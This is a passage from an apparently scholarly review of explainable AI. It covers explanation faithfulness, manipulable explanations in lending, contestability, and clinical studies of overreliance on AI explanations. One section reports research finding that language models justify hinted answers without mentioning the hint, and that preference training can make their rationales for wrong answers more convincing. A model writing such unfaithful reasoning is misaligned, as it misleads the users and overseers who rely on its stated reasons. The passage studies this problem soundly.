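Clark and colleagues tested five explanation methods, including a version of SHAP for images, and found that they did not reliably show whether a watermark had been a useful clue in a network's training. On photographs with the watermark, the watermarked area typically received about twice the average importance, whichever set of photographs the network had learned from. The presence of the watermark in the photograph accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, while its usefulness during training accounted for only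 2% to 3%. For several methods, the emphasis on the watermark reversed when the researchers recoded brightness so that dark pixels had the higher numbers, although the pictures were the same and the networks performed about as well.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect what stands out in the picture, but their experiment does not quite prove that the maps were unfaithful. Networks that had never seen a watermark in training got 90% of pairs right on clean photographs but only 85% on the set where most of the dogs had a watermark. The watermark evidently affected their scores, so a map that highlighted it could have been accurate. Networks trained on the evenly distributed watermark may also have used it to correct the brightness of the fur underneath. The experiment is better evidence that a highlighted watermark does not prove the network has learned a shortcut. It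 covers one type of network, with the explanation methods at their default settings, and does not include Grad-CAM or LIME.

### Several explanations for one output

Faithfulness tests are more pressing because explanation methods can disagree. Krishna and colleagues studied this "disagreement problem", in which different methods applied to the same output rank the inputs differently. A single method can also give inconsistent explanations. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) traces this to randomness in the groups of inputs that the software samples, the reference people it uses to fill in absent inputs, and the training of the model.

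Explanations can disagree without any of them being false. In the credit example, the importance of debt depended on the reference person and on whether the explanation was about the score or the decision. All of those calculations were correct, but they measured different things. The lender usually chooses one explanation to give the applicant, while a developer can look at all of them.

In Machine Learning for Science (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues base their case against post-hoc explanations on the conflict of interest between those who give explanations and those who receive them. In a cooperative setting, such as a developer looking for faults in her own model, the person who produces the explanation wants it to be accurate. When an applicant contests a refusal, the lender has different interests from the applicant and can choose the method and settings that produce the explanation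 it prefers. The applicant would struggle to prove that this was improper, because there is no agreed standard for which explanation is right. A misleading explanation can also harm applicants who rely on it to object or to improve their next application. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that the party running a model can also deliberately manipulate explanations.

In AlgorithmWatch's *"Explainable AI" doesn't work for online services*, Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan of the French National Center for Scientific Research compare an online service to a nightclub bouncer who can hide orders to keep out people of colour by telling them they are wearing the wrong shoes. Their proof concerns a single explanation from a system that the recipient cannot inspect. Someone who collected the explanations given to many people might notice that others had been let in wearing the same shoes.

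A regulator could fix the method, the output to be explained and the reference group before any decision is made, so that the lender could not choose them after seeing the result. This answers part of the objection, but somebody would still need access to the model to check that the lender had followed the rules, and the prescribed explanation might omit what matters most in a particular case. The argument is strongest where an interested party supplies a single explanation that nobody else can reproduce.

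### Reasons that a language model writes

Researchers can test a language model's stated reasoning by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a different option from the one the model chose. If the model reliably switches to the hinted option, the hint caused the change, and a faithful account of the reasoning would have to mention it. In experiments of this kind, Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models often justified the hinted answer step by step without mentioning the hint. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that the problem persisted in reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

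The equivalent in a hospital would be a request form where the referring doctor has already written "pneumonia?". If the model follows this suggestion but its rationale mentions only a white patch and a blurred border, the radiologist will take the model's answer for an independent second opinion, when it partly repeats what the first doctor thought. *Attention Without Grounding* cites concurrent work on a similar weakness, in which medical vision-language models under social pressure agreed with the user at the expense of what the image showed.

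A hint experiment shows only whether the model left out the influence that the researcher planted. Whether or not the model mentions the hint, it may omit other influences, and some of the other reasons it gives may be accurate. The results also are not an error rate for ordinary questions, which may contain no hint, or many that nobody has noticed. But they show that readers cannot assume the stated steps are a complete record of the calculation.

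The written justification that a user sees may also leave out intermediate reasoning that the model used. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two in its definition and lists unfaithfulness among the known weaknesses of such justifications. Its experiments suggest that training a model on people's preferences can make the justifications of its wrong answers more convincing, as one would expect if people reward answers that sound good and cannot observe the calculation.

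### A faithful explanation does not show that the decision was right

Even when an explanation passes every test and describes the model accurately, readers usually also want to know whether the patient is ill or the applicant would repay. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that most feature attributions measure associations relative to a chosen reference, and that people in high-stakes fields often misread these associations as causes.

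*cc-Shapley* (2026) gives an example of a model that predicts diabetes from two inputs. The first input rises with diabetes but also with the second input, much as blood sugar rises both with diabetes and after a meal. A good model must discount a high value of the first input when the second accounts for it, so the second gets a negative Shapley share. A reader might conclude that the second input protects against diabetes, although it has no effect on the disease. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024) argues that popular methods systematically give importance to inputs that have no connection of their own with what the model predicts.

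People can also read too much into a counterfactual explanation. An applicant who hears that an income of £45,000 would have been enough will probably assume that £50,000 would be too. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows that such assumptions can be false for models with a complex boundary between approval and refusal. It proposes adding a statement to the explanation of what the recipient can validly conclude from it for that particular model.

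Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove a more general limit in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They judge a lender by its own aims. The lender chooses how much risk to accept, and a decision is correct if the applicant's true probability of repaying, given the facts about him, falls on the right side of that threshold. The lender doesn't know the true probability, so it uses the model's estimate. The researchers then ask what a refused applicant can infer when an explanation conflicts with common sense. They generously assume that his common sense is right.

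Suppose a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000, and a counterfactual explanation shows that it would have approved him at £30,100. If the intuition that very similar people should get the same decision applies here, one of the two decisions must be wrong. The explanation doesn't show which one, so the refusal may have been right and the approval at £30,100 wrong.

The result for LIME is weaker. The applicant knows that a higher income should never count against him, but the explanation gives income a negative weight. This could happen because LIME's formula fits the network badly, so the theorem requires the average squared gap between the two to be smaller than the variance of the formula's income term. It also assumes that the software varies the inputs independently. Under these conditions, the network must misjudge the probability for someone near the applicant. This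 error need not change any decision. A lender that requires a 70% chance of repayment will refuse someone whose chance is 60%, whether the network estimates it correctly or wrongly puts it at 50%.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove a similar result for Anchors, a method that finds a set of facts which almost always leads the model to the same decision for similar people. Suppose the model nearly always refuses people who have recently changed jobs, and the applicant correctly believes that large savings are enough to justify approval. If enough people similar to him have both large savings and a recent job change, the model must be deciding some of their cases wrongly, though, again, perhaps not his.

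Judging a model by whether its explanations match our intuitions relies on the strong assumption that those intuitions are correct. A lender may rightly approve an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract. People with very high incomes may be less likely to repay because their earnings are irregular. When an intuition is wrong, we can't conclude anything about the model from a conflict between that intuition and the explanation.

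The theorems cover three methods and three intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues expect the conclusion to hold for other methods, but they have not proved it. They also set aside ethical objections, for which explanations can be more useful. For example, Wachter and colleagues' search raised a Black student's predicted grade by changing her race, which gave her grounds to object even if the prediction was accurate.

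Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that could show a refusal was wrong by the lender's own standard, none of which requires the model's reasons. One comes from retraining the model with other equally defensible settings. If 70 of 100 such models refuse the applicant and 30 approve him, either the 70 or the 30 are wrong about him. The lender's model, as an arbitrary member of this group, has at least a 30% chance of being wrong, provided that the facts on file are correct and the lender has no good reason to prefer its own version.

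The applicant can also show that his file contains an error and that the model would have approved him with the correct information. Or he can supply information the model never received. For example, a student flagged for cheating by software could produce early drafts and the document's version history. A professor who saw these would reconsider even if the software had made the best possible use of the answers alone.

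An explanation can help someone discover such evidence, as when a counterfactual explanation mentions a missed payment that never happened. But Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, consider counterfactual explanations an inefficient way to detect errors in the data or the computation. Each one mentions only a few inputs, while a copy of the file would let the applicant check all of them. Huang and Grote propose letting people test their own counterfactuals on the model a limited number of times, and Freiesleben and colleagues recommend something similar. The applicant would then choose which changes to try, giving the lender less control over what the applicant learns.

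### Finding faults with imperfect explanations

Even severe critics of post-hoc explanations accept that they can help with debugging. Afroogh and colleagues do so while rejecting the broader aim of explaining models that nobody can read. A developer doesn't need the explanation to be right every time, because she can check it by looking at the training data and running the model again. Ribeiro and colleagues could do this when LIME listed the word "Posting" as evidence of atheism.

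The best-known case is a classifier that had to distinguish horses from cars. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) noticed that its heat maps highlighted a photographer's watermark, and found that the watermark appeared more often in one kind of picture than in the other. The classifier could therefore use the watermark instead of the animal. Medical models have similarly relied on chest tubes and the markers of portable X-ray machines instead of signs of disease.

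Clark and colleagues designed their watermark experiment partly to re-examine this case, using the same method with the same settings. They found that the watermark stood out whether or not the network had learned to use it. The original map may therefore have highlighted the watermark because the watermark was conspicuous. The discovery was still genuine, but it was the check of the training data that established it. A less visible cue, such as a slight difference in contrast between two hospitals' scanners, might not have shown up on the map.

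Testing the network on pictures where the watermark is no longer a clue exposes the shortcut more reliably than a heat map does. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, the fall from 92% to 79% revealed the shortcut without a heat map. However, a developer will only assemble those pictures if she already suspects the watermark, and a heat map can prompt that suspicion.

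## Do explanations help people notice a wrong output?

Unlike a developer, a doctor treating a patient usually has only the output, the explanation and her own judgement. The explanation helps her notice errors if it makes her less likely to accept a wrong output but no less likely to accept a correct one. An explanation that makes every output more convincing will also raise her accuracy, as long as the program is usually right. A study therefore has to report results for correct and wrong outputs separately to tell these two effects apart.

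A study of explanations also has to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with a prediction, and then with a prediction and a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% when the heat map was added. That second increase could easily be due to chance. Someone who compared only the first and last figures might credit the heat map with an improvement of six points.

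### A warning that clinicians missed

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues directly tested this question in a study published in JAMA. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states nine short descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

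The clinicians saw two vignettes without AI, and their baseline accuracy on these was 73.0%. Six more came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. In the last vignette, a hypothetical colleague gave an opinion. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps with the predictions.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features of the X-ray, such as older patients' low bone density. A clinician who noticed this had good reason to distrust the prediction. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a trade publication, that her team had considered these maps obvious and expected participants to see that something was wrong.

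The table gives the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heat maps reduced the damage from the biased model by an estimated 2.3 points, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true effect could be anything from a slight harm to a moderate benefit. Even an improvement of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without AI. The apparent benefit of heat maps with the standard model is also uncertain, because the two intervals overlap widely.

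According to The Hospitalist, the biased predictions mainly reduced specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have. A patient with heart failure might then receive treatment for pneumonia as well.

This experiment tested whether a faithful explanation of a wrong output would expose the error. One reason for the disappointing result may be that clinicians had to infer so much from the explanation. When the model was responding to the patient's age, they saw only a patch of colour over the bones. They had to know what the colours meant, notice that the bones have nothing to do with pneumonia, and decide to give the prediction less weight. Radiologists might have done better, since the participants were clinicians who decide on treatment and may have understood the maps less well.

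### Lay people judging moles

Xu and colleagues, whose study of skin diseases appeared in Nature Medicine in August 2026, compared several kinds of explanation. Their preprint describes an experiment with 623 people who had no medical training. After a short tutorial on the signs of melanoma, each person decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The photographs came from a collection with equal numbers of melanomas and harmless moles, and of patients with light and dark skin. The researchers chose the 12 so that the classifier was right about ten and wrong about two.

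Each participant saw either a prediction with the classifier's confidence or the same prediction with one kind of explanation. Average accuracy was 69.7% without AI and 75.8% with it. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| What participants saw | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
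| With similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every increase in the gain from correct predictions came with an increase in the loss from wrong ones, and the loss was about 1.6 or 1.7 times the gain for all four versions. This would be expected if explanations made people follow the classifier more often, whether or not it was right. An explanation that helped them recognise errors would have reduced the loss, or at least raised the gain without raising the loss. The evidence is clearest for the written rationale, which caused a significantly larger loss than the prediction alone when the classifier was wrong.

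Wrong predictions lower people's accuracy more than correct ones raise it, partly because of how often people are right on their own. Participants were right about 70% of the time without AI. If this also held for the photographs that the classifier got wrong, their accuracy could fall by 70 percentage points on those photographs but rise by only 30 on the others. A person who changed her answer in the same share of disagreements, whether the classifier was right or wrong, would lose more than twice as much accuracy from wrong predictions as she gained from correct ones. The actual ratio was lower. Participants may have noticed some errors, or the photographs that the classifier got wrong may also have been harder for people.

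Three dermatologists scored the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the classifier was right but the explanation was poor, written rationales helped lay people more than the other types did, by 11.7 points over heat maps and 9.2 points over similar cases. So a rationale did not need to be good to persuade them. Zewe adds in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a report for MIT News, that lay people found explanations more convincing when these were vague or generic.

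When the classifier was wrong, written rationales also made participants' confidence a less reliable guide to whether they were right. A health app that asked users how sure they felt, and sent only the unsure ones to a doctor, would miss some users the rationale had misled.

### What an average conceals

The written rationale produced the highest overall accuracy in this experiment, so a company could truthfully advertise it as the most helpful explanation, even though it led more people to accept the classifier's mistakes. In 1,000 judgements with the study's error rate, the classifier would label 833 photographs correctly and 167 incorrectly. Compared with the prediction alone, the rationale would add about 40 correct answers in the first group and remove about 11 in the second, raising overall accuracy by almost three percentage points.

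In general, if the classifier is right in a fraction p of cases, the average change in accuracy is

p · gain − (1 − p) · loss

With the written rationale, the gain is 13.4 points when the classifier is right and the loss is 21.1 points when it is wrong. On average, lay people would therefore do worse than without any AI if the classifier were right less than about 61% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, the average would rise by 11.7 points, but the loss on each wrong prediction would still be 21.1 points. This calculation assumes that people respond in the same way however often the classifier errs. If they check less as it improves, the loss on each wrong prediction will grow even though the average change is still positive.

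Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. Most of the improvement in the lay experiment came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. Since half of the photographs showed melanomas and overall accuracy rose by about six points, accuracy on melanomas can only have risen by about one point. The participants raised fewer false alarms but hardly got better at recognising cancer, which matters most to someone deciding whether to see a doctor.

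*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes patients who arrive at an appointment convinced of an AI's wrong diagnosis. The doctor then has to find the right diagnosis and talk the patient out of the wrong one. If an AI's explanation wrongly reassures someone, they may not make an appointment at all.

### Were the physicians really resistant?

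In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues tested 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years' experience. The physicians could type up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, most of which showed eczema, Lyme disease, a rash called pityriasis rosea or a rare skin lymphoma. The researchers chose the photographs so that the program would be right about 79% of the time.

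The physicians' first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time without AI, and their accuracy rose by 21.5 points with it. When the program was wrong, their accuracy changed by two points at most, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted the program's errors because of their expertise.

The figures support this only weakly. Someone who is right 11.5% of the time can lose at most 11.5 points of accuracy, whereas the lay participants could lose about 70. Suppose a physician wrongly diagnoses eczema, then switches to Lyme disease, which is also wrong, because the program suggests it. She has followed a wrong output, but her accuracy for that patient is still zero. Counting how often physicians adopted the program's wrong diagnosis would be more informative.

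The physicians also made little use of many correct outputs. Copying the program would have made about 79% of their first diagnoses right, but only about 33% were. Nearly 60% of their lists of three included the right diagnosis, so they probably often added the program's answer without putting it first. Giving the program little weight protects physicians from its errors even if they can't tell which outputs are wrong, but it also wastes the correct ones.

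Physicians gained 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with a written rationale, the opposite of the ranking among lay people. This difference is not statistically significant either, so it does not establish that rationales helped physicians less than the prediction alone. The rationales may have helped in another way, because with them the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely than without AI, even when the program was wrong. This could matter in practice, since a doctor who knows she is unsure can order a test or refer the patient to a specialist.

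Lay people and physicians are hard to compare here because their tasks differed. The lay people chose between two answers for a mole, while the physicians had to name a disease from hundreds of possibilities. Xu and colleagues therefore also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who depended on the program more than the physicians did. This is better evidence that experience helps than the comparison with lay people.

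But the measure of dependence complicates this comparison too. The researchers classed participants as deferential if they answered correctly only when the program was right. A student who ignored the program but did not know the answers to the cases it got wrong could meet this definition, so less knowledgeable people will meet it more often, whatever they think of AI. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people had been less accurate to begin with, at 65.8% against 72.5%.

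The researchers also picked photographs on which the program did much better than it usually did. Its balanced accuracy on the four main diseases, which gives each disease equal weight, was 47.8%. Picking photographs this way is reasonable for studying how people respond to a fairly accurate program, but the physicians' improvement does not show how well they would have done with this program in a clinic.

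### Seeing the program's answer first

In both experiments, some participants gave their own diagnosis before they saw the program's. Others saw its output and explanation along with the photograph, then reconsidered their answer after the program hid both.

Among physicians who received written rationales, seeing the AI's output first raised the share of deferential participants by 19 percentage points. Among lay people, the increase averaged 8.4 points and could have been due to chance. The order made almost no difference to final accuracy, which differed by about half a point among lay people and two points among physicians, neither significant. Average accuracy may have changed so little, even with more people following the AI completely, because following it usually led to the right answer.

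According to Columbia DBMI, physicians are vulnerable to wrong outputs because of the order in which they see the software's advice and form their own opinion. The evidence that this order increases deference is suggestive, but a hospital that changed it because of this study should not expect a large improvement in overall accuracy. The hospital might still want doctors to record an independent opinion first, for example so that a later reviewer could see what they thought before the software influenced them.

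In the Singapore clinic, the doctor's habits determine whether she sees the AI's scores or the X-ray first. She may open the table of scores first even if the clinic's rules give her the final decision.

### More favourable results

Some experiments have found that people make more accurate decisions when they see an explanation with a model's prediction than when they see the prediction alone. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* compared the diagnoses 76 dermatologists made when they saw only an AI's prediction with those they made when they also saw an explanation. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles they classified correctly) was 79.9% with the prediction alone and 82.7% with the explanation added. A difference this large would be unlikely if explanations had no effect.

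With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. Some of these changes would have happened by chance, since nobody performs equally well on every set of images, so the explanations did not necessarily harm all 20. But a hospital that introduced this system could not assume that every doctor would benefit.

The study also tracked the dermatologists' eye movements. Their gaze came to rest more often when they disagreed with the system and when a lesion was complex, which the researchers interpret as greater mental effort. Disagreement may therefore make doctors look more carefully. But this would not help a doctor who accepts a wrong output at once, and looking more carefully does not guarantee the right diagnosis.

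An earlier study in this line of research, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found strong agreement between the system's explanations and those that dermatologists give. It also found that dermatologists had more confidence in their diagnoses, and more trust in the system, than with conventional AI. Greater trust helps a hospital that wants its staff to adopt the software, but it benefits patients only if doctors trust correct outputs more than wrong ones.

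*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable view of written rationales, based on a randomised experiment with 101 US radiologists who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and typed the diagnosis in their own words. The experiment compared several formats of explanation. A list of alternative diagnoses may affect a reader differently from a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

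The cases came from the New England Journal of Medicine's Image Challenge, a published quiz. Their descriptions averaged 55 words, whereas radiologists work with the full file and often with earlier scans. Some of the cases might also have been in a language model's training data, which would make the model more accurate in the experiment than on new patients. These limitations don't invalidate the comparison between formats, but they make the result a weaker guide to what would happen in a radiology department.

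*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports another positive result, but the advice in this pilot study was always correct. Participants could improve by accepting it more often, so the result shows that explanations can encourage people to follow good advice. The study did not test whether participants would have noticed bad advice, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

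Other studies measure only what people think of an explanation. The systematic review describes an experiment in which 118 participants who were not medical experts preferred counterfactual explanations to LIME and another method in terms of understanding, trust and satisfaction. It also covers a survey in which 97 clinicians gave Grad-CAM high marks for being understandable and trustworthy. The neurosurgeons' experience suggests that such ratings are a poor guide to diagnostic benefit, and the experiment with lay people suggests that a convincing explanation can be dangerous.

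### Why the results differ

Experts and lay readers may differ most in what they can check. If an explanation mentions an irregular border, a dermatologist can check the output against the mole itself and compare the mole with the many others she has seen. A lay person can look at the same border, but most moles are slightly irregular and he doesn't know how much irregularity is suspicious. He may start to see the sign because the text mentions it. Xuhai Xu, quoted by Columbia DBMI, says that for a less experienced user the explanation "may become part of the evidence".

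The participants in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment were trained clinicians, but interpreting the heat map required a different kind of expertise. The map offered a clue about the model's behaviour rather than a sign they could check in the patient. A doctor who has treated respiratory failure for years may not know what it means when the map highlights the bones.

Differences in baseline accuracy also explain part of the apparent contradiction between the two studies. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study were right 73% of the time without AI, so wrong predictions could lower their accuracy a lot. The physicians who diagnosed skin diseases were rarely right without AI, so their accuracy could hardly fall. The two results therefore don't show that primary care physicians resist AI errors better than hospital clinicians do.

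The type of explanation also matters. Xu and colleagues suggest that written rationales persuade lay people because reading a finished story takes less effort than interpreting colours or comparing photographs. This fits their results, but they did not measure how much effort people made.

The instructions to the language model may also matter. The researchers asked GPT-4V only to justify the classifier's diagnosis, so when the classifier was wrong, readers saw only arguments for the wrong diagnosis. A system that also listed the signs against its diagnosis might work better. Xu and colleagues recommend showing doctors conflicting features when their diagnosis differs from the program's, but they did not test this.

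GPT-4V was also an early model, and the participants took part in 2024. A newer model might describe photographs more accurately and leave fewer opportunities for error, but it might also write better arguments for a wrong diagnosis if a classifier supplies one. The study does not show which effect would be larger, so its figure of 21.1 points can't be assumed to hold for written rationales in general.

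Finally, the studies differ in how often the AI was wrong. Half of the AI predictions in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment came from a deliberately biased model. The lay participants saw two wrong predictions in twelve, and the strep throat study included none. Xu and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues, in which primary care physicians used two versions of a program for skin diseases. The gap in their performance between light and dark skin narrowed with the version that was 84% accurate and widened with the one that was 47% accurate. The same kind of assistance can therefore reduce or increase unequal treatment, depending on the model's accuracy.

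### From vignettes to patients

Participants in these experiments worked on a screen, where a mistake could not harm a real patient. In Jabbour and colleagues' web survey, they were also younger than clinicians generally are. The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study saw a photograph without knowing the patient's age or history, and they could not examine the skin or order a test. Their accuracy of 11.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how well they would diagnose their own patients.

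The mix of cases was also artificial, because half of the photographs in the lay experiment showed melanomas. Suppose one mole in a hundred is a melanoma, and a classifier correctly identifies 85% of melanomas and 85% of harmless moles. Out of 1,000 moles, it would correctly flag eight or nine melanomas and wrongly flag almost 150 harmless moles, so about 95% of its warnings would be false. People using an app with this classifier might learn to ignore its warnings, or many of them might visit a doctor unnecessarily. An experiment with equal numbers of both kinds of mole cannot show which.

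Time could make doctors better or worse at noticing wrong outputs. A doctor who uses one program for months can learn its habits, as the Singapore doctors did when they found that it reported too many abnormalities. A survey participant who sees twelve photographs has much less chance to do this, particularly if nobody tells them which answers were wrong. But a doctor who sees forty-odd patients a day has less time than a survey participant to examine a heat map, and may forget to check a program that has been right all week.

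For these reasons, the experiments are more reliable as comparisons than as forecasts. Clinicians missed the warning even when the researchers had tried to make it obvious, which is good reason to doubt that a heat map will reveal a biased model. But a hospital can't use these results to predict how many misdiagnoses to expect, or whether its own staff would do better with a particular product.

Studies in live care could show whether explanations help people notice a wrong output, but observing a program in use is not enough to isolate the effect of its explanations. The interviews with Singapore doctors describe real practice, but every doctor had access to the heat map, so no comparable group saw only the prediction. The systematic review classed only eight of its 51 studies as having a low risk of bias, and these include prospective deployments as well as surveys and controlled experiments.

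In a suitable trial, researchers would randomly show doctors either the prediction alone or the prediction with an explanation. They would establish the correct diagnosis by other means and analyse the wrong outputs separately. The trial would need many patients because most outputs are correct. Suppose that a program errs in 5% of cases and that doctors catch half of its errors without an explanation. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 60%, researchers would need nearly 400 wrong outputs in each group, and so about 7,700 patients in each. A clinic that takes as many X-rays as the one in Singapore, 587 in ten weeks, would need about five years to enrol both groups.

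## Why do people accept explanations without checking them?

Checking a program's output takes a doctor time, and most checks only confirm that the program was right, so skipping some of them can be sensible. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, often unconsciously. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking easy enough to be worth the effort.

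### When a check is worth the effort

Suppose a program is wrong in 10% of cases, a check has a 50% chance of finding an error, and an error that nobody finds costs the equivalent of 100 minutes of work. The expected gain from a check is

p · d · L = 0.10 · 0.50 · 100 = 5 minutes

where p is the error rate, d is the chance that the check finds an error and L is the loss. Someone who compares this gain with the effort will skip a check that takes eight minutes and do one that takes two. An explanation that shortens the check from eight minutes to two would therefore bring more errors to light.

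An explanation can also discourage checking, because people decide whether to check based on how often they think the program errs. If the program is wrong in 10% of cases but fluent reasons persuade the reader that it is wrong in only 2%, the gain from checking seems to fall to 1 minute, and she skips even the two-minute check.

The value of a check also depends on who bears the loss. A loan officer who refuses a reliable applicant may never hear of him again. If she feels only a fifth of the loss, a check is worth one minute of her time, and she will skip a two-minute check even if she knows the true error rate. Requiring a human to review every output does not change this unless the reviewer also gets more time or a stronger reason to look. The formula is simplified and leaves out the risk that checking will lead someone to reject a correct output.

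### Evidence from mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five online experiments with 731 participants, who had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit. Its accuracy was usually 80%, about the same as that of people working alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw an explanation, a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake.

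The highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit in mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, but it reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50. The largest mazes take a long time to solve, so following the path saves much more effort there. Written directions ("left, up, right") described the same kind of path but were harder to follow, and people who received them accepted wrong exits about as often as people who received no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw it ever accepted a wrong exit.

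Participants also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. This suggests that overreliance is partly a choice, since people who followed the AI only because the explanation had biased them would not have responded to the larger reward.

The cost-benefit account did not predict every result. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the highlighted path to help in medium mazes too, and suggested afterwards that these mazes may not have been hard enough. Almost any result can fit a cost-benefit account if nobody measures the costs separately. In their fifth experiment, they tried to measure them by offering participants 100 credits for solving a maze without the explanation or a smaller sum for solving it with one. People gave up about 17 more credits for the explanation in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path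 than for written directions.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested people on mazes, which have one definite answer. The explanations contained everything needed to check that answer, and mistakes harmed nobody. The researchers acknowledge that people may behave differently in medicine or law, where more is at stake and explanations are less complete.

### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

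*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a decision-maker only to the extent that it lets her verify the output. It compares mazes to mathematical problems that are slow to solve but quick to check once someone supplies a solution. Similarly, if a program answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted source, the reader can confirm the answer in seconds.

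A heat map rarely lets a doctor check a program's diagnosis. If the program reports pneumonia and highlights the lower lung, the doctor knows where to look but still has to decide whether the patient has pneumonia. Fok and Weld accept that a map can reveal an obvious error, for example by marking something outside the lung on a scan for lung cancer. However, a program can give a wrong diagnosis with a sensible map or a correct one with an absurd map. A doctor who rejects the output because of the map then has to make the diagnosis from scratch, so the map has saved her no time.

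Some explanations help people check one answer but not the opposite one. In a maze, a proposed path that runs through a wall does not prove that there is no other way to the exit. Similarly, a mark on a suspected tumour gives a radiologist a spot to examine, but if the program classes a film as normal, she has to search the whole film to check whether it missed something.

In lending and criminal justice, nobody can verify the prediction when making the decision, because it concerns the future. Fok and Weld note that age may correlate with reoffending, but that there is no perfect way to predict what a person will do. A loan officer can still verify an input, such as a missed payment on the applicant's file.

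To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies and ask whether people with AI did better than either people or AI alone. People with AI did better in all five tasks where the explanation allowed verification, but not in 21 of the other 24. In the remaining three they did better, but equally so without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and did so after the results were known. The five successes were also mazes and question-answering tasks, while the failures included sepsis treatment, lending and pretrial detention, so the type of task may account for part of the difference.

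Fok and Weld consider an explanation's faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. Someone who has confirmed Einstein's birthplace does not need to know whether the program found it using the sentence it gave as an explanation. This argument is convincing for a decision-maker, but not for a reviewer, who needs a faithful account of how the program reached its answer.

They also object to judging people only by results. A person who is right 60% of the time would be sensible, when unsure, to accept the answer of an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even in the rare case where that answer is wrong.

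### Explanations and sources from language models

Language models usually give reasons for their answers, and these reasons are quick to read but can take much longer to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of such reasons with that of links to sources. They asked 308 US adults eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictional language model called Theta, half of which were wrong. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta and how long they took.

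| What Theta provided | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong | Minutes when right | Minutes when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.24 | 1.39 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.30 | 1.44 |

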